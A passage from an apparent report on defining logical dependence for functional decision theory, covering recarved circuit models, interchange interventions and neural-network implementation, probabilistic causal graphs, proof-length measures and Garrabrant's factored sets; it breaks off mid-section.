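Even when we know all the logical relations, there can be several acceptable sets of variables, and they can disagree about what depends on what. The circuit of three comparing gates from Geiger and colleagues is an example. Call its four inputs, each 0 or 1, A1 to A4, and call the model M:

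- B1 is 1 if A1 matches A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 matches A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 matches B2, and 0 otherwise.

Another model, M*, has the same inputs and the same output:

- D1 is 1 if A1 matches A2, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 takes all four inputs and has the value that C has in M. It is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise.
- C copies D2.

Each model is a recarving of the other, which means that it describes the same states with different variables and loses no information. (Technical papers call this translation.) If we know B1 and B2, we can work out D1 and D2, because D1 equals B1, and D2 is 1 exactly when B1 matches B2. We can also go back, because B2 is 1 exactly when D1 matches D2. These are the values when nobody intervenes:

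| First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B1 and D1 have the same equation and the same value in every row, but setting them has different effects. Suppose all four inputs are 0, so both pairs match and C is 1. If we set B1 to 0 in M, B2 is still 1, so B1 and B2 no longer match and C becomes 0. If we set D1 to 0 in M*, C is still 1, because C copies D2, which takes its value from the inputs.

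There is a change to M* that has the same effect as setting B1 to 0 in M, but it involves two equations. Geiger and colleagues describe this correspondence, and the derivation here is this report's own:

1. After we set B1 to 0 in M, B2 still compares A3 with A4.
2. D1 equals B1, so in M* we have to set D1 to 0.
3. D2 is 1 exactly when B1 matches B2. Since B1 is now 0, D2 has to be 1 exactly when B2 is 0, which is when A3 differs from A4.
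4. We therefore replace D2's equation with "1 if A3 differs from A4, and 0 otherwise". C still copies D2.

With all inputs at 0, A3 does not differ from A4, so D2 and C are both 0, which agrees with M.

A simple intervention in M becomes a complicated change in M*, and vice versa, so this complexity doesn't show that M has the real variables and M* has contrived ones. For example, setting D1 to 0 in M* corresponds in M to setting B1 to 0 and giving B2 a new equation, which makes B2 equal 1 exactly when one pair of inputs matches and the other doesn't. Someone who started with D1 and D2 would think that M had the contrived variables.

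A technician can find out which model to use for a physical circuit by holding the gate that compares A1 with A2 at 0. If a separate gate compares A3 with A4, and the last gate reads both comparisons, the output will change. If one large gate reads all four inputs instead, the gate that compares A1 with A2 affects nothing, and the output will stay the same. More generally, Halpern and Hitchcock say that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once a modeller has chosen them, "the world" determines which equations are correct.

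Both circuits compute the same function, but the function itself has no gates whose values we could hold fixed. The answer to "Do both pairs match, or neither?" depends logically on the answer to "Does the first pair match?" in M but not in M*, even though the two models give the same output for all sixteen possible inputs.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting with elementary actions instead of variables, to avoid the familiar circularity in the notion of an intervention. They take a set of these actions as basic and define the direction of causation by what the actions change.

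Their example is an urn of blue and red balls. Suppose the elementary actions are swapping a ball for one of the other colour, and adding or removing a red ball. A swap keeps the total the same, so it changes both the blue number and the red number. Adding or removing a red ball changes only the red number. On their definition, the blue number therefore causes the red number. If we could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the red number would cause the blue number, even though a swap would be the same action as before.

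This approach is reasonable for an urn, where we can check which actions are available. We could also use it to choose between M and M* for a physical circuit, if we count holding a gate as an elementary action. But no action changes what 7 × 13 is. We would have to make up a list of imaginary actions, and that list would determine the direction of dependence.

A preference for simplicity might also help to choose variables. Eberhardt examines how far simplicity and the possibility of intervening can help. Woodward assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. Simplicity slightly favours M, which needs six arrows, over M*, which needs seven. But simplicity is not much use to a functional decision theorist. The model of 7 × 13, 13 × 7 and 7 × 14 with the fewest arrows lists their values as 91, 91 and 98. It has no arrows,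 so none of the products depends on any other in that model.

### Joint possibility has no direction

The charge of circularity may still be premature. The rule requires us to know which combinations of values are possible, and facts about which values can occur together are symmetric. If two values can't occur together, that leaves open which variable depends on the other, if either does. For example, we can know that Martha can't say hello loudly without saying hello, even if we have no view about dependence. So perhaps we can use symmetric facts to choose the variables, and then use interventions to find out which variables depend on which.

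Schenone's theory also contains a similar condition, although he doesn't present it as a requirement of logical independence. He assumes that every combination of values has some probability, however small. A ticket that pays $1 if a given combination occurs is therefore always worth something. A ticket that pays if Martha says hello loudly without saying hello is worthless, so her two variables don't meet the condition. Two people could agree about which tickets are worthless even if they disagreed about every causal question.

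This reply seems right but incomplete. A rule about joint possibility doesn't presuppose a directed relation, so it passes the same-relation test. But a rule can pass that test and still pick out the wrong variables, and the circuit shows that this one may not settle which variables to use. In the table, B1 and B2 take all four combinations of 0 and 1, and so do D1 and D2. The variables in each pair can be set independently of each other, so joint possibility gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

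### Fixed computations always pass

The rule is even less useful for fixed computations. The argument from here to the end of the section is this report's own. As with noninterference, a quantity with only one possible value is trivially independent of everything else, so under the rule, 7 × 13 and 13 × 7 can be set independently.

Any other set of fixed computations also passes, including an agent's decision procedure and an exact copy of it running on the same input. The rule was meant to stop us from giving separate variables to things that can't vary separately, but it doesn't do this for fixed computations.

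We could let each product be 93 as well as 91, which gives four combinations. Someone who thinks the products should share a variable wants to exclude the two in which they differ and keep the one in which both are 93. But only the combination in which both are 91 is possible, so this person can't exclude the two for being impossible without also excluding the one in which both are 93.

Perhaps the relevant values are the ones that a reasoner can't yet rule out. This has some appeal in decision theory, because agents usually don't know what their own procedure will return until they have finished deliberating. Consider a pupil who has been told that 7 × 13 and 13 × 7 are each either 91 or 93, and who then learns more:

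| What the pupil knows | Combinations still open | May the products have separate variables? |
|---|---|---|
| Each product is 91 or 93 | 4 | Yes |
| Also, the order of multiplication doesn't matter | 2 | No |
| Also, 7 × 13 is 91 | 1 | Yes |

The rule links the two products only in the middle row, where the pupil already accepts that they must be equal but doesn't yet know what they are. Similarly, if an agent is sure that a predictor runs the same procedure she does, she can rule out their giving different outputs, so under the rule she uses one variable. She may use two if she suspects that the predictor runs a different procedure. In each case the model represents what she already believes about the connection.

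That may be enough to describe how an agent reasons, but it does not define a relation between the computations themselves. Two agents with different beliefs would get different answers, and neither could use its answer to show that the other was wrong. Appealing to a perfectly informed reasoner would not settle the matter, because that reasoner would know every product, so every set of variables would pass again.

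### Letting the inputs vary

A more promising repair is to let the inputs vary. If we replace 7 and 13 with m and n, which can be any whole numbers, then m × n and n × m can each take many values, so the rule is no longer empty. The two products are always equal, so one can't be 91 while the other is 93. They therefore can't be set separately and should share a variable. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares want to say about the two calculators, and we reached it without assuming any directed dependence.

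We can also use the repair to identify some coincidences. For example, 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 both equal 4, but if we replace every 2 with n, n × n and n + n agree only when n is 0 or 2. However, this result depends on which numbers we treat as inputs. If we keep the first 2 in the product and replace the others, we get 2 × n and n + n, which always agree.

We also have to decide which inputs vary together. The Paris and Tokyo calculators have separate keyboards, so if one person types 7 × 13 and the other types 5 × 9, the displays show 91 and 45. Because any two products can appear together, the calculators need separate variables. They share one only if we stipulate that both always receive the same numbers. That stipulation may be sensible for twins facing the same prisoner's dilemma, but we have to make it before we can apply the rule.

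A more basic problem is that the rule now excludes too much. If we consider only the functions in M, without any hardware that could fail, B1, B2 and C take just four of the eight possible combinations as the inputs vary, as the table shows. For example, C can't be 0 when B1 and B2 are both 1, because C is 1 by definition when they match. So the rule doesn't allow B1, B2 and C in the same model.

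The same thing happens in models other than the circuit. Suppose the value of Y follows logically from the value of X, and Y is 1 when X is 1 and 2 when X is 2. Then X can't be 1 while Y is 2, so X and Y are not independently settable. The same argument applies to any model that contains a computation and everything that determines its value, unless that value never changes. The rule therefore excludes any model that shows how a computation gets its result from others.

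Physical causes don't have this problem because the laws that connect them are not truths of logic. Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall, but the needle could have stayed up while the pressure was low, so a modeller can consider that combination.

We could try to include C in the model by treating B2 and the inputs as background. B1 and C then take all four combinations of values as the background varies, so they pass the test of joint possibility. But C is 1 exactly when B1 matches B2, which also means that B1 is 1 exactly when C matches B2. This test therefore gives us no reason to draw the arrow from B1 to C instead of from C to B1.

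Even if we solved these problems, varying the inputs would leave out the case that functional decision theory is about, in which the procedure returns a different output on the same input. Suppose an agent and her twin run a procedure that takes the stakes of their game as its input. The procedure returns "cooperate" when mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and "defect" when it pays only $500. If we vary the stakes, we learn that the twins' moves match across games. But the agent wants to know what would happen if the procedure returned "defect" in the $1,000,000 game, and none of these runs includes that case.

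Machine learning researchers use a technique that comes closer to it, called an interchange intervention, which runs a system on one input but gives a chosen variable the value it would have had on another. In the circuit, we can leave all four inputs at 0 and set B1 to 0, the value it would have had if A2 had been 1. Geiger and colleagues note that such interventions use only values that variables take on actual inputs, so we don't need to invent a value like 93 for a product that is always 91.

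We could run the twins' game with $1,000,000 at stake and insert the "defect" that the procedure returns when the stakes are low. Both twins defect if the model has one variable for the procedure's output and both moves copy it, but if each twin's output has its own variable, only the one we change defects. Varying the inputs together may have persuaded us to use one variable, but only because we had already stipulated that both twins face the same stakes. If the procedure cooperates whatever the stakes are, there is no "defect" output to insert. Its output then has only one possible value even when the inputs vary, and it is independently settable with respect to everything, including its twin's output.

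## Deciding whether two systems run the same computation

Suppose we have settled which variables to use, and one of them stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure. We still have to decide which physical systems depend on it. In the twins' game, Soares and Levinstein think the agent controls what her twin's algorithm does "because those are the same algorithm".

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) describes a predictor who uses an agent's nationality to predict her choice, because Scots tend to choose one way and the English the other. The predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats the connection as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as causal decision theory. The theory therefore needs a test for whether two systems carry out the same computation,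 or related ones. MacAskill thinks there is no objective fact about whether they do.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill's example is an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. The foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and none wherever ours would show one, so for 7 × 13 it shows −91. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator multiplies and then negates the answer, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people there use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill argues that no fact about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. He concludes that even when a predictor simulates an agent, there is no fact about whether it runs her algorithm, and so no fact about what she should do according to functional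 decision theory.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the two calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning their states correspond one to one. On this view, it doesn't matter whether we call the algorithms the same. If an agent answers in English and her simulation answers in French, we match the answers that have the same role in the problem and ignore the language.

This reply deals with the example. Suppose 7 × 13 were 93. If the foreign calculator multiplies and then negates, it would show −93. If it multiplies and writes positive numbers with a minus sign, it would also show −93. The two descriptions disagree about whether the algorithms are the same, but they agree about the display, which is what an agent needs to know. (They don't give a direction of dependence between the calculators, though. We can say that the foreign one works out 91 and adds a minus sign, or that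 the ordinary one works out −91 and drops it.)

MacAskill also raises a more general worry that is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping takes the states of the process to the states of the algorithm, and there can be many such mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to map onto an agent's decision procedure. In that case, the economy would have been different if her procedure had returned something else, and she would have to consider this when deciding whether to cooperate with her twin.

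In comments on a draft of the essay, Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory, agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks we need facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. That is a reason to hope such facts exist, but it doesn't show that they do. He also suggests that claims about what would follow from a different output could be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian.

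Demski's other reply is that causal decision theory leaves a similar gap, because it takes the causal structure of a problem as given. He imagines a robot that plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation's moves than that the two run on separate computers. However, the robot could test whether it has this control by choosing its moves with a coin that the simulation doesn't have, and we have no similar test for logical dependence.

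### Matching interventions

Geiger and colleagues give an account of implementation that rules out some mappings by requiring them to respect interventions. Let L be a causal model of a physical system and H a causal model of a computation. We need one mapping, τ, from states of L to states of H, and another, ω, from interventions on L to interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, they must satisfy this condition:

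τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the device, let it run, and translate its final state. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the computation, and work out the result. The condition is that both sides give the same result.

To build the mapping, we may first recarve the device's variables. We then give each variable in H its own group of the new variables, and ignore any differences within a group that don't matter to H. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small neural network, a system that passes numbers through layers of simple units. It is meant to implement the circuit of three comparing gates. One unit computes A1 − A2 and another computes A2 − A1, and each gives 0 instead of a negative number. If the two inputs match, both units are 0, and otherwise one of them is positive. The two units together can therefore stand for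 B1, which is 1 if the inputs match. Holding both units at 0 corresponds to setting B1 to 1.

On this account, a system implements a computation if we can get from the system to the computation by an allowed recarving followed by a grouping of this kind. If we read the foreign calculator's "−91" as 91, making it show "−93" corresponds to setting the product to 93. If we read "−91" in the usual way, making it show "−93" corresponds to setting the negated product to −93. Both readings satisfy the matching condition, so the calculator implements both computations.

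Networks that learn from examples rarely have such tidy units. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network that had learned the circuit's task of comparing two pairs. The researchers found no groups of units that corresponded to B1 and B2, but they found matches after rotating the space of the units' values, which means replacing the values with certain weighted sums of them. The account therefore has to allow some ways of redividing a system into parts, which leaves open which ones it should allow.

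### If we allow every recarving

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the account becomes trivial if we allow all of them. Any neural network then implements any algorithm for its task, provided that:

- We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with sentences.
- Different inputs always put each layer in different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
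- For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer leads to that output.
- The network is big enough to give each variable in the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right output for every input.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those made after other interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable in practice, although some networks violate them.

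The proof works by putting the desired answers into the recarving. Suppose a network does the circuit's task, and we want to show that it implements the circuit:

1. Recarve a layer so that each new variable on its own encodes the whole state of the layer, and therefore the whole input. A single real number has enough digits for this.
2. Choose one new variable to stand for B1, and give it the value it would have had on another input. This variable now encodes one input while the rest encode another, a mixture that never occurs when the network runs normally.
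3. Decide which state of the original units this mixture corresponds to. Since the mixture never occurs normally, we can pick any unused state, so we pick one that makes the later layers give the output that the circuit requires.

We never run out of unused states, because a layer has a continuum of possible states and normal runs use only countably many of them.

To show instead that the network implements the recarved circuit, in which the same change makes no difference to the output, we pick a different state in step 3. Whoever builds the recarving therefore determines the results of the interventions, just as whoever wrote the program that detects overrides determined its results.

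### Training the recarvings

Sutter and colleagues also trained some recarvings, because a proof that one exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They began with a three-layer network, with 16 units per layer, that had learned to compare two pairs of objects with over 99% accuracy. For each candidate algorithm, they trained a recarving on 1,280,000 interventions to make the network's output after each intervention match the algorithm's. They then scored it by how often the outputs matched on 10,000 new interventions.

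One algorithm computes both comparisons and then compares the results, as the circuit does. Its score fell substantially in the third layer with linear recarvings, which replace the units' values with weighted sums, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear recarvings. With non-linear recarvings, it even scored over 80% on untrained networks, whose connections were still random.

Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models from the Pythia family, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm works out which of the two people is the giver and then names the other. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear recarvings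 got perfect scores on untrained models of every size.

An untrained model can score so well because the score covers only what happens after an intervention, and the recarving, which has in effect learned the task, helps determine that. Without an intervention, the untrained model still can't name the right person. It therefore doesn't meet the last condition of the theorem. It also doesn't implement the algorithm on Geiger and colleagues' account, because the matching condition also covers ordinary runs. The experiments show that a high score is poor evidence of implementation when the recarvings are powerful enough, not that random networks implement the algorithm.

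Geiger and colleagues play down the theorem by saying that Sutter and colleagues found the mappings strikingly hard to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of only one of the algorithms, which copies the first object and works out everything else in a single step. Its score stayed at about 50% on a task with two possible answers, whichever kind of recarving Sutter and colleagues used. When trained on the full set of interventions, the recarving got no more than 55% even on its training examples. When trained on only 1,000, it got over 99% of them right, so it was probably too small to memorise the full set. For the other algorithms, the reversible networks usually learned mappings that worked on new interventions, though there were some difficulties, such as one version of the largest language model for which no recarving worked.

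In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose which algorithm the network would use. The network had to decide whether the second of three pairs matches and at least one of the other two does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, then whether either result is true. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, then whether both results are true. The two algorithms are logically equivalent but have different intermediate steps.

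The researchers trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's intermediate steps in particular units, and others to do the same with the second's. These are the approximate scores in the layer they chose:

| Algorithm built into the network | Its score with linear recarvings | The other algorithm's score with linear recarvings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 75% |
| Second | 100% | 65% |

With non-linear recarvings, the differences almost disappeared. The scores of 100% with linear recarvings are unsurprising, because the researchers had put the steps in individual units, and leaving the units as they are counts as a linear recarving. The lower scores are more informative because they show that linear recarvings can't make every algorithm fit.

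### Grounds for restricting the recarvings

We can avoid triviality by restricting which recarvings are allowed, but the definition would be circular if choosing the restriction required us to know already what depends logically on what.

The case for linear recarvings doesn't require this. It rests on how networks work. Each layer of a typical network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. This may not hold for every network. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although they know of no such case in a language model trained on general text. Sutter and colleagues found that scores with linear recarvings followed a language model's actual ability more closely than scores with non-linear ones. They take this as an intuitive reason to favour linear recarvings,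 but admit that they can't make the intuition precise. Restricting recarvings to linear ones still doesn't help to choose between the two descriptions of the foreign calculator, because reversing a sign is multiplying by −1, which is linear.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest looking for algorithms in parts that are "native to how the system works". A technician can find the native parts of a circuit by holding its gates at different values, without assuming anything about logical dependence. The native parts of a large network or a brain are much harder to identify. It would also be circular to choose a predictor's parts because they make it match the agent, and then cite the match as evidence that the predictor and the agent run the same procedure.

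The most promising restriction is that a recarving must help predict what the system does with new inputs. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces because she has learned the general algorithm should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the language model with 410 million parameters, using one set of names to train the recarving and another to test it. Even the complex recarvings failed on the untrained model, but on the trained one the non-linear recarving was perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

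Someone can apply this test without having any view about logical dependence, and the result can surprise them. But the new inputs have to differ enough from the old ones. The perfect scores on untrained language models were also for new sentences, but the names in those sentences were familiar.

So we can decide what a physical system computes without vicious circularity, although the answer may not be unique. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and with what we want to explain. This is fine for a neuroscientist, but an agent deciding whether to cooperate gets conflicting advice if one restriction implies that the other player runs her procedure and another implies that he doesn't. She could use whichever restriction best predicts his choices, but being a good predictor is not enough for functional decision theory, since her nationality may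 also predict her choices well.

### Two networks that implement the same circuit

Suppose we agree on a restriction and find that two separately built networks both implement the three-gate circuit. Changing one network still doesn't affect the other, just as rewiring the Paris calculator didn't affect the one in Tokyo.

Both networks match the same abstract circuit, but this doesn't create a route from one to the other. The matching condition compares one device with one computation. If we apply it to both networks, we learn that they give the same output for the same input, and that corresponding changes inside them have corresponding effects. To conclude that both outputs would have been different if the abstract circuit's output had been different, we would still have to add a variable for the circuit's output, as we did with P for the calculators.

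The experiments also take the mathematical facts for granted. If researchers made a network answer 93 to 7 × 13, they would still use ordinary arithmetic to work out what the matching computation gives next. They would learn what the network does with a wrong answer, as they would by overriding a variable in a program, but not what would follow if 7 × 13 really were 93.

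## Starting from something other than logical interventions

All the definitions so far start with an intervention and use it to find out what depends on what. We could instead get the dependences from another source, then use them to work out what a logical intervention would do. That would break the circle, provided the other source doesn't itself rely on logical dependence. Candidates include a reasoner's probabilities, the lengths of proofs, and an agent's preferences.

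### Reading the graph off probabilities

Scientists often infer causes from statistics without running an experiment. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives the example of a population in which anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If no common cause is missing from the data, we would naturally conclude that anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure. If high blood pressure caused the other two, we would expect them to be correlated with each other.

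*Operationalizing FDT* applies this idea to logical facts. Suppose someone hasn't worked out 7 × 13 and is fairly sure, but not certain, that the calculators in Paris and Tokyo work. The displays are correlated for her, because learning that Paris shows 91 would make her expect 91 in Tokyo. Once she knows the product, learning what Paris shows no longer changes what she expects in Tokyo. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from the product to both displays, but it also fits a chain from Paris through the product to Tokyo, and the same chain reversed.

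A further fact can decide between these graphs. Suppose the battery in Paris may be low, and a low battery makes errors more likely. The battery's state is evidence about what the Paris display shows but not about what 7 × 13 is. If the display influenced the product, the battery would be evidence about the product too. We can therefore infer, without a logical intervention, that the arrow runs from the product to the display.

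Papineau cites a theorem that further possible correlations like this one would settle any case the existing ones leave open, though those further correlations may not actually exist. The post also relies on further correlations. It acknowledges that several graphs can fit one distribution and still imply different effects of interventions, but argues that real causal graphs are rich enough that we can probably find a correlation to rule out the wrong ones.

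This hope fails when each fact can be deduced from the other. If our reasoner knows that 7 × 14 is 7 more than 7 × 13, any evidence about one product is equally good evidence about the other. No third fact can be correlated with only one of them, so she can't tell from her probabilities which depends on which.

The post's own procedure starts with "an intuitive guess" at the graph. The reasoner then checks whether her probabilities obey the independences the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do. When several graphs pass this check, the one she ends up with depends on her guess, which is an opinion about what depends on what. The post acknowledges that a proper formalisation would do without the guess.

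The method also requires the reasoner to be uncertain about the facts involved. As we saw with noninterference, a fact she is certain of is independent of everything else, so if she knows her multiplication tables, she has to forget them first. The post suggests returning to an earlier state of knowledge. One version uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer, and takes the probabilities it assigned before it had the answer.

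It isn't obvious how much the reasoner should forget. If she forgets that 7 × 13 is 91 but remembers that 7 × 14 is 98 and that the difference is 7, she will immediately know the answer again. If she forgets both products but remembers the difference, they are perfectly correlated for her. If she forgets the difference too, the products may be unrelated for her. The post raises the question of how to forget a fact's value without forgetting its relationship to other facts, but has no specific proposal.

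### From the graph to an intervention

The post's definition of a logical intervention is fairly simple once we have a graph. In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs 1. If she is already in town and treats that as settled, she gains nothing by paying.

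Under the post's definition, she forgets everything she has observed that is downstream of her procedure's output, including that she is in town. She then cuts any arrows that lead into the output and sets it. (The post leaves open whether to cut these arrows, which matters in some other problems.) Setting the output to "pay" is worth 999 and setting it to "don't pay" is worth 0, so she pays. She needs the graph to know what to forget, but that isn't circular if the graph came from her probabilities.

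Papineau no longer thinks that causation is just a pattern of correlations. One of his counterexamples, which he credits to Pearl, is a bell that rings when two fair coins show the same face. Each coin helps to cause the ringing, but the chance of ringing is one half whether a given coin lands heads or tails, so neither coin is correlated with the ringing.

He now thinks that the direction of causation comes from laws together with independent background influences. Let W be weight, A anxiety and H blood pressure, on suitable scales, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ stand for everything else that affects each of them:

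W = e₁

A = e₂

H = W + A + e₃

We can rearrange these equations so that blood pressure comes first:

H = e₁ + e₂ + e₃

W = H − (e₂ + e₃)

A = H − (e₁ + e₃)

Both sets of equations allow the same values. But if e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent of one another, the background terms in the second set are not, because they overlap. Papineau thinks this is why blood pressure is the effect and not the cause. He admits that people can contrive equations that have independent background terms but run against the true direction, and he thinks further requirements would exclude them.

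Papineau also notes that a successful probabilistic theory would make Woodward's definition non-circular, because probabilities could identify the other causes that an intervention has to leave alone. But he means objective probabilities, and the objective probability that 7 × 13 is 91 is 1. The product has no background influences that could vary, so we can only use somebody's uncertainty instead.

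The probabilistic definition passes the reduction test because we can define conditional independence without mentioning logical dependence. It also passes the same-relation test, because people who disagree about whether one product depends on another can still agree about a third person's probabilities. A beginner with suitably uncertain beliefs could get started if we drop the initial guess. But the definition fails the uniqueness test for facts that determine each other, such as the products we were trying to put in order.

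### Comparing the lengths of proofs

The post's other proposal requires no forgetting. It counts two facts as related if proving both together is shorter than proving each separately. If L(A) is the length of the shortest proof of A, and L(A, B) is the length of the shortest proof of both, then A and B are related when:

L(A, B) < L(A) + L(B)

To see how this works, suppose that the only way to prove a product is by repeated addition, and that we measure a proof by its number of additions. Adding up thirteen sevens takes 12 additions and adding up fourteen takes 13. Proving both results takes only 13, because the running total reaches 91 on its way to 98. Since 13 is less than 25, the two facts are related. By contrast, 5 × 9 takes 8 additions, none of which helps with 7 × 13, so proving both takes the full 20. (The post would extend the measure to heuristic arguments, because people are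 often confident of things they can't prove.)

The measure is symmetric. Proving 7 × 13 and 7 × 14 together saves 12 additions, whichever we mention first, so we can't use the saving to decide which fact depends on the other.

A commenter on the post objects that the measure covers only positive dependence, because having a proof of one fact can't make another harder to prove, whereas learning one fact can make another less probable. A reply explains that we can put the two proofs one after the other, so a proof of both never needs to be longer than the two combined, apart from a few extra symbols.

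This matters when an agent plays against a contrary opponent who runs the agent's procedure and then does the opposite. The proof of what this opponent does overlaps heavily with the proof of what the agent does, as an exact twin's would. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish the two opponents, though the agent would want to cooperate only with the twin. This objection isn't decisive, because the arrows in a causal graph don't distinguish them either. We also need equations for that, but the measure doesn't supply them.

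Proof length could supply a direction in another way. Abram Demski's *Logical Time* considers a program that proves every theorem in some order, such as shortest proof first, and treats a fact as earlier if the program proves it sooner. If we measure proof length by counting additions, 7 × 13 is earlier than 7 × 14, but 5 × 9 is earlier than both and unrelated to either. To get dependence from this order, we would have to combine it with the measure of relatedness, so that a fact depends on the earlier facts it is related to.

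The order also changes with the rules of proof. If we can only add 7 each time, 7 × 15 takes 14 additions and 7 × 16 takes 15, so 7 × 15 is earlier. If we can add any two totals already reached, 7 × 16 is earlier, because it takes four additions by doubling (14, 28, 56, 112) while 7 × 15 takes five.

Demski describes a similar problem in decision theory. A predictor who uses a stronger logic than the agent may find a shorter proof of what she will do. The agent then judges that the prediction comes earlier in logical time than her choice, and concludes that she can't influence it. Agents who act as if they control the predictor would do better. Demski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to try to formalise it except through logical causality.

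Definitions based on proof length pass the reduction and same-relation tests, and a beginner can search for proofs. They pass the uniqueness test only after we choose the rules of proof. For an agent facing Demski's predictor, the obvious choice of rules also gives an answer that a functional decision theorist would reject.

### Factored sets

Both of the post's proposals assume that we already have a list of facts to relate. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that Pearl's methods depend heavily on this assumption. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant points out that Pearl infers causes from statistics together with a division of the world into variables. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason well but from the wrong variables. In *Finite Factored Sets*, a set of slides for a talk,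 Garrabrant calls Pearl's approach "cheating" for relying on this division.

Garrabrant's alternative starts with a set of possible worlds and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable. For example, if the worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the variables include the first digit X, the second digit Y, and D, which is whether the digits differ. Any two of these determine the third, so together they violate the rule that variables must be independently settable, but Garrabrant allows all three.

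A factorisation is a set of variables that work like coordinates, so that each combination of their values picks out exactly one world. X and Y form a factorisation of the four worlds. So do X and D, and so do Y and D. Given a factorisation, Garrabrant defines three further notions:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that settles its value.
- One variable is earlier than another if its history is part of the other's history but not the whole of it.
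- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.

If the factors are X and D, the history of X is X alone, while the history of Y contains both factors, so X is earlier than Y. If the factors are X and Y, neither is earlier. Probabilities can help us choose between these factorisations.

Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3, and there is an independent 0.1 chance that Y differs from X. The four worlds then have these probabilities:

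| X | Y | Do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.27 |

The probability that Y is 1 is 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34. X and Y are correlated, since Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if X is 1 and with probability 0.1 if X is 0. With just these two variables, Pearl's method can't determine a direction, because an arrow either way would fit. But we can also consider D, which is independent of X, since the digits differ with probability 0.1 whatever X is. D is not independent of Y, since the digits differ with probability about 0.21 if Y is 1 and about 0.05 if Y is 0.

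Garrabrant proves that X is then earlier than Y. The argument goes like this:

1. X is independent of D, so we infer that their histories have no factor in common.
2. D can be either "yes" or "no", so its history contains at least one factor.
3. Y and D together settle X. The history of X must therefore lie within the combined histories of Y and D. It has nothing in common with the history of D, so it lies within the history of Y.
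4. X and Y together settle D, so by the same reasoning the history of D also lies within the history of Y.
5. The history of Y therefore contains the history of X and at least one more factor, which makes X earlier.

This works even if there are other factors nobody has thought of. Only the first step goes beyond logic, because two variables can be independent by coincidence, whereas orthogonal variables are independent whatever probabilities we give the factors. Someone who thinks Y comes first could say that Y is 1 with probability 0.34, and that X is then 1 with probability 27/34 if Y is 1 and 1/22 if Y is 0. This gives the same table, but X and D are then independent only because these three probabilities happen to have the right values. If the probability that Y is 1 rose to 0.5 and the other two stayed the same, X and D would be correlated.

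The method can fail when the probabilities happen to take particular values. If X were 1 with probability 0.5, Y would be independent of D as well, and the same argument would also put Y first. X and D together settle Y, just as the two coins settle whether Papineau's bell rings. Because X would then be like a fair coin, Y wouldn't be correlated with D even though Y depends on D.

### Where the probabilities come from

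Suppose 300 out of 1,000 agents defect, and a predictor who simulates them is wrong about 10% of the defectors and 10% of the cooperators. Let X be an agent's choice and Y the prediction, with 1 meaning defection. The proportions match those in the table, so the choice comes earlier than the prediction.

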